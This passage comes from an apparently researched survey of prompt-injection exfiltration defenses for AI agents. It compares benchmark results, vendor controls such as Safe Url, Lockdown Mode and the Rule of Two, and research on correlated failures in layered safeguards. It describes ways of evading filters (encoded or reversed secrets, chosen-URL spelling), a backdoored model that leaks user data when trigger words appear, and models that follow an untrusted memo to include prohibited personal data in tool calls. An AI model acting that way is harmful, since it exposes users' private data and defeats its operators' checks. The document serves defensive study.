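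The scoring explains much of this result. The filter blocks a reply if it contains text from the system prompt. The leak score checks the reply for the three secrets, the chatbot's name and any seven consecutive words from that prompt. The filter therefore blocks almost any reply that would have scored above zero. A reply with a secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter and also scored zero, so a real leak would have counted as a success for the defense.

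The scoring also did not reward the attacking model for learning this trick, because the model kept the messages with the highest leak scores and an encoded secret scored zero. The paper acknowledges that encoded or paraphrased secrets could escape both the filter and the score. This is a realistic risk, since reversing the token got past Rahman and Kim's exact-match guard in all 20 trials.

The same scoring makes the other defenses look worse than they were in one test, which combined all of them without the output filter. Leaks occurred in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but none scored above 0.10. A single leaked secret scores 0.30, so no reply contained a complete secret in plain text. The leaks must have been fragments of ordinary instructions or the chatbot's name. The combined input-side defenses therefore also protected the secrets, at least from being copied word for word.

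Swept AI sells tools for testing AI systems. The paper advises companies to keep sensitive AI systems away from the public until they have verified their defenses with "tools like Swept AI". The company therefore has a reason to emphasize how easily defenses fail, but no obvious reason to prefer output filters.

### When a zero is a finding

A result of zero successful attacks is informative if the researchers could have recorded a leak that the defense allowed. If the defense and the measurement use the same rule to identify leaks, the experiment will record no successful attacks even if data leaks.

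Unusually, Rahman and Kim acknowledge that their guard blocks exactly what they count as a leak of the plain token, so its result of zero leaks follows from the definition. In 720 new trials with the guard on, they checked only that the models issued the leaking requests and that the guard caught them. For encoded tokens, they used a separate scorer that could decode every form, including those the guard did not know. This scorer could therefore detect leaks that the guard missed, and it found some.

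An allow-list also has zero leaks by definition if a leak means data sent to an unlisted server. The guarantee is still useful if the developer installs the check on every path and the definition covers everything the company cares about. To make it an empirical finding, researchers would have to count every secret that reaches the attacker, including through a listed service. Neither Lan and colleagues nor Rahman and Kim tried that.

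A benchmark can hide the same problem. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built an origin-based gate. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, it allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the account has paid that recipient before. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero over 288 combinations of tasks and attacks, and the researchers confirmed that the agent had tried to pay the attacker. But in eight other cases, the agent sent the injected payment to someone in the account's history instead. The gate permits such payments, and AgentDojo doesn't count them as successful attacks because the money did not reach the attacker, even though the user would still have lost it to the wrong person.

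### Leaks that look like ordinary searches

In all of these experiments, the model worked as intended until it read the attacker's text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) instead trained the leak into the model. In its scenario, an attacker publishes an open model as a specialist assistant, for example for people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. When a question contains certain ordinary words from that field, the model reads the user's stored details, encodes them and adds them to what looks like a search request. The attacker's server records the details and returns relevant information, so the user still gets a helpful answer.

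Zhang and Pei trained three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The models tried to leak data in response to more than 94% of questions that contained the trigger words. With triggers of two or more words, they did so for at most 0.3% of unrelated questions, and their scores on a standard test of conversation fell by less than 1%. A company that tested such a model before using it would probably notice nothing wrong.

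They also tested two widely used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, on the text that the attacker's server returned. About 99% of the relevant answers passed. The answers contained nothing malicious and the data had already left in the request, so passing them was hardly an error.

The test was fairer to the filters when the server also tried to make the model ask for more details. Text with explicit instructions passed NeMo Guardrails in 40% of cases and LLM Guard in 27%. When a second trained model rewrote those instructions as factual remarks, for example that costs vary by region, the pass rates rose to 87% and 81%. Zhang and Pei calculated that an attacker could collect about eight of ten personal details in five turns from a fully cooperative user. If each turn had a 50% chance of keeping both the conversation and the trigger going, the number would fall to between two and three.

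An egress control is a natural defense here because there may be no injected instruction to find, but Zhang and Pei did not test one. They recommend lists of approved servers, limits on how much each tool can send, and a rule against reading private memory and contacting an arbitrary server in the same sequence of actions. They concede that restricting a search assistant to approved servers would make it much less useful, and that looking for encoded data instead would raise many false alarms. A list of approved servers would also fail if the company had approved the attacker's server as a source of information.

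### What the checks cost

Few of these studies measured how an egress control affects ordinary work. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison of a payload-reading check with an input-side defense in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They tested two language-model filters on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The Minimizer strips each tool call of private data that the task doesn't need, and the Sanitizer strips each tool result of suspected instructions. The table also includes the NOMOS gate, which never reads the payload. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS with a different model, and its figures here cover only AgentDojo's banking tasks. All figures are percentages.

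| Defense | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizer (payload-reading egress check) | 57.7 | 18.2 | 83.0 | 70.0 |
| Sanitizer (input filter) | 57.7 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 74.1 |
| Minimizer and Sanitizer | 57.7 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 58.4 |
| NOMOS gate (payload-blind check) | 46.5 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 70.8 |

In this test, the input filter stopped more attacks than the payload-reading egress check and interfered less with the tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Minimizer, because some of AgentDojo's attacks try to make a payment or change a record, and removing private data doesn't prevent that. The attacks in the table were also fixed in advance, which favors the Sanitizer. Even so, the Minimizer often removed information that the task needed, and it had to infer what was necessary for every call.

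The gate's loss of about 8 percentage points is uncertain because there were only 16 ordinary tasks. Yu and colleagues traced it to tasks in which the agent learns the recipient from something it reads. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the gate blocks the payment. It can't distinguish a genuine bill from one that an attacker has edited, so it is safe here only because it blocks both.

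*NetInjectBench* (2026) tested a fixed list of permitted actions, rather than destinations, for agents that manage computer networks. On 120 harmless diagnostic scenarios, the agent with the list was as useful as the agent without it. But the list blocked all 30 high-impact changes that the network's owner had approved. Testing only routine work would have missed this loss of usefulness, and an average across all tasks could obscure it.

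An allow-list of destinations does not stop private data from going to an approved tool for the wrong purpose. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude and DeepSeek models on preparing a product offer. A policy prohibited using the customer's age, gender, income and occupation, but an untrusted memo said the offer required them. The models put at least one prohibited detail into the tool call in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, depending on the model. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek models stopped including prohibited details, but the three Claude models still included them in 8 of 18 sessions. The experiment captured the calls before any data left, so these are attempted leaks. An allow-list would have let them through because the task required that tool. Blocking them would require a check that reads the data and applies rules about which details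 each tool may receive.

### Live agents with stronger models

A test closer to real use produced less perfect results. In *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran agents that executed real commands on Linux, using two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.1. Their defense, Argus, monitors the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or a network connection. This lets it track what a helper program does after a harmless-looking tool call.

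Argus compares these operations with what the user asked for. It uses fixed rules where they are enough and otherwise analyzes meaning. If an operation doesn't fit, Argus stops only the program responsible and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can find another way to finish the task. The agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their usefulness.

Argus stopped between 61.1% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model. Kashyap and colleagues checked the outcomes against a record of what the programs had done, so they could count attacks that Argus missed. Unlike an allow-list, Argus also has to assess whether an operation suits the user's request. This lets the agent contact servers that nobody listed in advance, but the assessment can be wrong.

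## How deployed products limit what agents can send

A company that sells an agent to millions of people can't cut it off from the internet, because customers' ordinary work depends on the same channels an attacker would use to leak data. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each blocked some of these channels completely and allowed others only under certain conditions, often that the user approves. Their documents describe the controls fairly well but contain almost no figures on how well the controls work in daily use.

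### Safe Url: addresses that were already public

Before ChatGPT opens a web address on its own, software checks whether that exact address was already public. OpenAI runs a crawler that finds and records public addresses as a search engine does, without access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is on record, ChatGPT may open it without asking. Otherwise, the software either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. OpenAI published this method in January 2026 and calls it Safe Url.

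The check depends on whether the crawler recorded an address before the agent wrote it. An address that ends in a user's access key doesn't exist until the agent writes it, so the crawler can't have recorded it.

OpenAI chose Safe Url over a list of trusted websites because of redirects and because a strict list would cause frequent warnings. Safe Url handles redirects better, since a forwarding address with a secret added to it would also be new.

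Safe Url must cause some unnecessary warnings. If a user asks about flights on certain dates, the address of the airline's results page may contain those dates, and probably no crawler has visited it. The dates come from the conversation, but the user wants the airline to have them. A link to a privately shared document or a story published a minute ago could also be missing from the record. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens.

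OpenAI presents Safe Url only as a way to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address of a page it opens. It doesn't make the page trustworthy or remove instructions from it, and data sent in an email or a form needs a separate check.

Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red considers Safe Url a significant improvement but not a complete solution. An attacker can still have the agent spell out a secret by choosing among prepared addresses, as in ZombieAgent, but only if the crawler has already recorded those addresses. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address the user types as safe for that chat.

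Rehberger reported the original image leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added an address check in December 2023 without explaining its rules, and Rehberger found several ways around it before OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025. Rehberger now worries most about adoption, because each team at OpenAI has to know about the check and build it into its own feature. OpenAI says that by March 2026, Safe Url covered page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research, which compiles reports from many sources. Programs that run inside ChatGPT are instead protected by a sandbox that asks for the user's consent when it detects unexpected communication.

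### Lockdown Mode: no live browsing

Safe Url still lets requests reach outside websites. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, prevents this during browsing by giving ChatGPT only stored copies of web pages. No live browsing request then leaves OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). This should also close the gap Rehberger describes, because an attacker with 36 indexed pages can't see which stored copies the agent reads.

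The price is high. Stored pages may be out of date or missing. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists other losses:

- Deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, don't work at all.
- ChatGPT may not show images from the web and can't download files to analyze, though users can still upload their own.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor can't use the network, even if the user would approve it.
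- Personal accounts lose the finance and shopping features.

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organizations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. The company recommends it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and considers it unnecessary for most users. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, called it a good way to break up the lethal trifecta.

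Connected apps are the main weak point. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any changes the agent might make there if they conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off every app, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. Writing to a trusted app is high-risk if outsiders might see what the agent wrote, which is how data leaked through the Atlassian support ticket. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data itself, but it gives the agent more private data to leak elsewhere.

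A user with a personal account can also switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This is convenient, but an injected instruction could make ChatGPT tell the user that the task requires switching it off. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, and mentions enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features as remaining risks.

### Network limits in coding agents

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a company that turns it on for its staff must configure Codex separately. Developers can give Codex internet access, for example to look up documentation. In the settings, they can restrict that access to listed domains and certain HTTP methods (types of web request). A GET request normally retrieves a page, and a POST request submits data.

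Allowing only GET requests would block an ordinary file upload, such as the one in the Claude Cowork leak. But a GET request can still carry an access key in its URL, so the domain list matters more for short secrets. The screen also shows an "Elevated Risk" label, which OpenAI plans to remove once it judges its protections good enough for general use.

Anthropic's Cowork uses a similar domain list, while Claude Code's auto mode relies on its classifier for tool calls. Anthropic addressed the July 2026 leak in its chat product with a stricter fixed rule, which also blocks some legitimate browsing. Claude's web-fetching tool can no longer follow links from pages it has fetched, Willison reports, so Claude can't use it to open a table of contents and then go to the right chapter.

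Other coding agents have relied on the user's approval, though not always consistently. *Takedown* (2025) compared the approval rules for several agents' web-fetching tools and found one agent that fetched pages without asking. Its context window contained the text of any files the developer had open, so an injected instruction could make the agent send that text to an attacker. Combined with another flaw, the attack could reach any file on the computer.

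Egress controls also cover only some of the risks in coding. In an example from OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a code repository contains instructions for an agent to install unapproved software and disable a security test. Egress controls help contain the attempt, but the most serious harm would be in the code itself, so rules on the repository have to block those changes.

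### Google and Microsoft: images, links and labels

Google handles images more simply than Microsoft, which gives Copilot a list of permitted servers. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini doesn't display any images from outside addresses. Users lose web pictures in their answers, but there is no permitted image server that could pass data on, as Bing did in SearchLeak.

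Links are harder to remove because people need them. Gemini checks links with Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious ones with a notice. This is closer to a block-list than an allow-list, so a domain an attacker has just registered might pass. Checkmarx, a security company, notes that Gemini's image rule stops leaks that need no click, but that data could still leak through links.

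The image rule also didn't apply to Gemini's tools. *Gemini Browsing Tool*, from Tenable, another security company, describes an attack in which Gemini put a user's saved information and location into a web address and opened it with its browsing tool, without asking for confirmation. Tenable's researchers had looked for a tool to exploit because Google restricted Gemini's replies so heavily. Google has since fixed the flaw.

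Google can change some of these rules faster than it can retrain a model. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that controls user confirmations, address cleaning, and which tools Gemini may use in sequence. When someone reports a new attack, Google can block it by changing a setting while it prepares training examples for its classifiers. The fix may be only a pattern that matches that one attack, so Google still needs to retrain the classifiers.

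Microsoft divides its defenses into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Its classifier, Prompt Shields, is probabilistic, while its blocks on outside images and certain untrusted links are deterministic. Microsoft published this description in July 2025, but SearchLeak still got an image past Copilot's safeguards the following year.

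Microsoft also lets companies limit what Copilot can read. An administrator can label sensitive files and use a data-loss prevention policy to stop Copilot from summarizing them. An injected instruction can't leak a file that never reaches the model, but employees can't get Copilot's help with that file either.

Companies don't always agree on what counts as a flaw. Checkmarx reports that Microsoft didn't commit to fixing a no-click leak in Copilot Chat because Microsoft didn't consider the leak a vulnerability.

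### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta offers developers a rule for deciding which of an agent's abilities to restrict. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, which usually means a person approves its actions. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta but broadened the last property, C, so the rule also covers harm without exfiltration. For example, an agent that can delete files has property C even if it can't send a message.

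Meta applies the rule to an assistant that manages a user's email. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from the real inbox, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after approval. Only the last option is an egress control, and it is the most practical one here because an email assistant that ignores strangers or can't read the inbox isn't much use.

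Other tasks call for different restrictions. A research agent that has to visit arbitrary websites can run in a browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. A coding agent with access to internal systems can be limited to reading material by trusted authors. This limit is an input filter based on a text's origin instead of its wording, so an attacker can't get past it by rephrasing an attack, but could by taking over a trusted author's account.

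An agent can also change its permissions during a session. It might research a question on the web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files, so it can't send them out.

| Control | What it blocks | Who can open it up | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Url | Automatic visits to unrecorded addresses | The user, one link at a time | Smooth access to new or personalized pages |
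| Lockdown Mode (off by default) | Live browsing and many connected features | The user for one chat; administrators for apps | Current information and tasks on websites |
| Codex network setting | Internet access that the developer hasn't granted | The developer, by domain and request type | Online documentation |
| Gemini's reply rules | Outside images and suspicious links | Google describes no override | Web pictures and some links |
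| Copilot's reply rules and file labels | Unlisted image servers, some links and labeled files | Administrators, for files | Help with labeled files |
| Rule of Two | One of three properties | A person who approves actions | Depends on the property |

### What a person can judge

Most of these designs leave the decision to the user when software can't make it. Microsoft calls this check the last line of defense. How well it works depends largely on what the user sees on the screen.

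When a user asks Gemini to delete Saturday's events, it lists the events it found before deleting them, so the user can compare the list with the request. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Because the email goes out under their name, users have reasons to read it even when they aren't worried about attacks.

A web address is harder to judge. Safe Url's warning shows the link, but ordinary links often contain long codes that look much like an encoded password. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that ChatGPT shows the user the information it would send, which is more promising if that information is readable.

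Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof about identical evidence also applies to people. A user's answer to an approval prompt is therefore informative when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as that they have never heard of the recipient. The prompt also has to appear before the data leaves, which it did not in Kiro.

In an example from OpenAI's company guide, a payment approval prompt could easily mislead the user. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, so a prompt that showed only those would look routine. To decide sensibly, the user would have to know that the agent is about to sign a new contract.

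People may also stop reading prompts if they see too many. OpenAI and Meta both warn about this, but neither reports how often users approve an action without reading. Users are likely to do so because malicious requests can be very rare. If an agent asks for approval 20 times each working day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack, the user would see one malicious request in about two years. If software could safely approve 95% of the harmless requests, the user would see about one prompt a day, and one in 500 would be malicious. Malicious prompts would still be rare, but reading one prompt a day carefully is much more realistic than reading 20.

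Developers who want fewer approval prompts must decide which actions are harmless, and they can be wrong. Willison describes a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Although only the user received the message, the program that displayed it could load images from outside servers, and those requests could carry the user's data to an attacker.

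OpenAI's guide points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't stop it from reading sensitive records or leaking them through another permitted route. Some agents also work in the background, with nobody to ask for approval. Meta acknowledges that such uses fit its rule poorly and is studying whether other AI systems could supervise them, though an attacker could then try to fool the supervisor as well.

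### Real attacks in 2026

Researchers have found many injected instructions on the public web, but few serious attempts to steal data. Google searched a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Most of the injections it found were pranks, business promotion, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than attacks researchers published in 2025. One of them was apparently a website owner's experiment.

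The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many websites that is, so the increase could be many or only a few. It expects the number and quality of attacks to rise, because agents can now do more and attackers can automate their work.

In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that a second search, by the security company Forcepoint, had also found injections on live websites. In July, the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was reporting that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

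In 5,200 tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models rarely followed instructions embedded in web pages. The tests covered 13 models and four ways of presenting a page. Compliance was highest, at up to 8%, when smaller models received the page as plain text. Keeping the page's structure lowered the rate, presumably because the model could tell a hidden comment from the main text. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

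These searches covered the public web, but many of the leaks researchers have demonstrated began with an email, an uploaded file or a sales inquiry. An attacker who targets one company has no reason to post the instructions where Google can find them. Google's archive also leaves out most social media and any page that requires a login. The companies that run email and office software can detect private attacks much more easily. Microsoft, one of those companies, has said that indirect injection is among the most common techniques in the AI flaws reported to it, but that statement is about vulnerability reports, not attacks on customers.

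Governments have published even less evidence about how often criminals use injections. David C's warning for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre instead explains why injections are hard to prevent.

### The missing counts

OpenAI has given the clearest account of what happens to attacks on a deployed product. In most of the cases it knows of, the model refuses because of its training, and Safe Url handles the rare cases when an attack persuades the model. This suggests that an input-side defense stops most attacks and an egress control catches some of the rest. But OpenAI can't count leaks that nobody noticed, and it doesn't say how many the "rare" cases are.

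Google tests its defenses by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other products with each defense on and off, which helps show what each defense adds. Gavish reports that training made attacks on Gemini less successful without making the model less efficient in ordinary use, but doesn't give the figures.

A count of warnings alone wouldn't show how well an address check works. Suppose a check shows 100,000 warnings in a month and users open the link anyway in 95,000 cases. In the other 5,000, the warning might have prevented a leak or made the user give up on a harmless page. If reviewers found that 20 of the warnings came from attacks and that users had stopped 15 of those, the company would know that the check had prevented 15 leaks, let five through and interrupted people unnecessarily 99,980 times. None of the companies' documents described here contains figures like these.

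Comparing customers who use a control with those who don't could also mislead. OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode to people attackers are especially likely to target, so those users might have more leaks than others even if the setting works well.

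## Whether two layers fail independently

Companies that combine input-side defenses with egress controls often justify the combination by multiplying the failure rates of the layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

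Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives the chance that both miss an attack only if the layers fail independently. A company could test this by running the attacks that got past one layer against the other. If the failures are independent, the other layer will miss those attacks about as often as it misses attacks in general.

### Why hard attacks break the multiplication

Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy to stop and that each of two layers misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 90% of those. Each layer then misses 9.9% of all attacks (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9). A company that measured the layers separately and multiplied the results would expect about 1% of attacks to get past both layers.

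Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard, and each layer misses 1% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 8.1%, of all attacks. Adding the second layer lowers the miss rate only from 9.9% to 8.1%, because an attack that got past the first layer is probably a hard one and has an 82% chance of getting past the second. This happens even if the layers share no code or training data, as long as the same attacks are hard for both.

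Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the general rule in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied systems in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority's answer. They proved that such programs fail independently only if every input that occurs in practice is equally likely to make a program fail. For two programs, the chance that both fail on the same input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across inputs. In the example above, that is 0.0098 + 0.0713 = 0.0811.

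A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of the programs that teams might write to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. Because some inputs are harder than others, the factor is about 100, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five.

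Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams worked in much the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose each layer in the example still finds 10% of attacks hard, but no attack is hard for both. Both layers then miss only 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.19% of attacks, about a fifth of the rate under independence.

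Two input filters that read the same text will probably miss the same attacks, while an egress control, which checks destinations, may miss different ones. This is the best theoretical argument for pairing an input filter with an egress control instead of another input filter.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

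Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their separate failure rates would have produced only about 126 tests with more than one failure.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program, because different students found the same parts of the problem difficult. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Copying is an unlikely explanation, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis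 involved students from both universities.

Knight and Leveson tested only one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. They concluded only that redundancy may help less than multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest.

### Rules and model judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often defenses for agents fail together. Yang collected 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands, including 560 that a defense should block. Yang tested every action separately against a set of 174 text-matching rules and each of four language-model judges, and could therefore count how many dangerous actions got past both defenses in any pair.

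| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang compared pairs with different miss rates by calculating how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. This number is the logarithm of the joint rate divided by the logarithm of the layers' geometric-mean miss rate. For the two judges in the table, it is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, so the second judge adds only about a third of what an independent one would. The rules and the judge together are equivalent to about 2.1 independent layers.

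The other pairs followed the same pattern. When Yang counted requests for human review as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and rules plus a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. An OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.26, so using judges from different companies made little difference.

A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A company could likewise buy a filter with a better benchmark score and get no additional protection.

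Yang did not establish that the rules and judges fail independently, because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate connection. On dangerous shell commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and the misses of the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. On a separate set of cloud and software-deployment actions, the rules missed 52.9% of what they should have blocked, so they would let a lot through even if their failures were independent of the judges' failures.

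The result supports combining different kinds of mechanism, but it doesn't directly test an input filter combined with an egress control. The rules and the judges checked only the proposed action, not the web page or email that might have caused it. The actions were also fixed in advance rather than revised to get past the layers.

### What an adaptive attacker changes

Knight and Leveson's experiment used randomly generated inputs, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If only one email in a million would get past both a filter and an egress control, a random test would almost never include it, but an attacker who finds that email can send it repeatedly. The joint miss rate over a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor measure of the risk, which depends on whether a single attack can get past every layer and how hard that attack is to find.

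A second layer can greatly or only slightly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, depending on what the attacker learns from each failure. Suppose each of two layers lets 1% of attempts through, independently. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 10,000 attempts on average to get past both. An attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt can beat one, keep what worked and then vary the rest to beat the other. If the changes that beat the second layer don't undo what beat the first, this takes about 100 attempts per layer, which add up to 200 instead of multiplying to 10,000. Telling users which check blocked a request may therefore help an attacker.

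*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites a 2026 attack by McKenzie and colleagues that broke a chain of safeguards one stage at a time. It also cites Littlewood and Strigini, who in 2004 described the adversary as a common cause of failure in redundant security systems.

In their own experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and used automated attacks to make it answer 100 harmful requests. These were jailbreaks, not indirect injections. Their main point is that joint failure can mean three different things:

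- The same harmful request gets past both safeguards, but with a different prompt written for each.
- The same prompt gets past both.
- A prompt written for the complete stack gets through it.

An attacker facing a finished product has to get past all its safeguards together, and results for separate safeguards don't predict how often that happens. Alotaibi and Ahmed had six safeguards besides their strongest, a classifier. Attacks on these six one at a time succeeded 65% to 75% of the time. If the safeguards failed independently, multiplying the six rates would give the success rate against all of them together, about 14%. Attacks on the complete six-layer stack succeeded 57% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed also stacked four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

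Much of that gap arises because multiplying the six safeguards' attack success rates counts the model's own resistance six times. Attacks on Vicuna with no safeguard succeeded only 74% of the time, so each safeguard's rate already includes that resistance. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Most of the six safeguards also barely stopped any attacks. The figures are therefore more useful as a warning about multiplying attack success rates than as a measure of how much good layers overlap.

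Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack on the undefended model several times. The results of two of these runs were about as similar as the results for any two safeguards. Much of what looks like shared failure can therefore come from requests that are easy to get answered whichever defense is present.

Combining layers can limit damage even when it doesn't prevent it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the worst leak past the input-side defenses scored 0.10 when they were combined and at least 0.9 when any one was used alone.

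### Common causes of joint failure

Engineers who build redundant hardware look for causes that could disable several parts at once. Agents have some obvious ones.

A company may use the same model as both the agent that does a task and the judge that checks whether the task has gone wrong. An attack that works on the agent could then also work on the judge. The BrowseSafe++ tests showed that this overlap is not complete. A developer can reduce it further by showing the judge only the user's request and the proposed action, without the page that influenced the agent. The attacker may still influence the judge through text in the action.

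Two checks may also use the same parser, the code that splits text into links, images and ordinary words. If the input filter and the filter on replies both use a parser that misses one way of writing a link, an attacker can get past both by writing the link that way. Giving each filter a different parser helps only if at least one of them interprets text the way the display program does. EchoLeak, in which one email got past three checks in turn, depended partly on a filter interpreting text differently from the display program.

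An input filter and an allow-list can fail together if both rely on the same list of trusted domains. To save time and avoid false alarms, a company might skip filtering for pages on domains that its allow-list already permits. An attacker could then put a malicious instruction on a permitted file-sharing site and collect the data there too.

The checks may even run in the same software, such as a gateway that all requests are supposed to pass through. Any request that bypasses the gateway then avoids all of the checks.

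Checks at different points don't necessarily back each other up. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides agents into seven layers, including memory and tools, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. On this view, a memory check and a tool check may each be the only defense against a different attack. Their miss rates should be multiplied only for attacks that both could stop. An egress control, for example, does not stop a falsified summary.

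### Three pairings compared

Suppose a company already has a classifier that checks incoming text and wants to add one more layer. The table compares three options by what a single attack would need to do.

| Added layer | What an attack needs besides getting past the classifier | What could make both fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | A story the judge also accepts | The same plausible wording |
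| Payload-reading filter | Data in a form the filter doesn't recognize | An ordinary-sounding request to rewrite the data |
| Allow-list | A permitted destination that the attacker can read | A skilled attacker, or the same trusted domain |

A model judge adds the least protection if it reads the same text as the classifier, because a false claim of authority can fool both. A judge that compares the proposed action with the user's request has different evidence and should share fewer failures with the classifier. Yang's judges were shown only actions, so the study's finding that a second judge added little applies most directly to two judges at the same point.

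When the egress filter reads payloads, an attacker has to evade both the filter and the input classifier, and evading one may make it harder to evade the other. An instruction to encode an access key may get the key past the filter but trigger the input classifier, as happened with Rahman and Kim's detector. Littlewood and Miller's theory allows for this kind of negative correlation between failures, but Rahman and Kim's test used only 30 pages, and nobody revised them to fool the detector. The advantage is smaller for ordinary documents, because a request such as summarizing a report in French sounds harmless and leaves little of the original wording for the filter to match.

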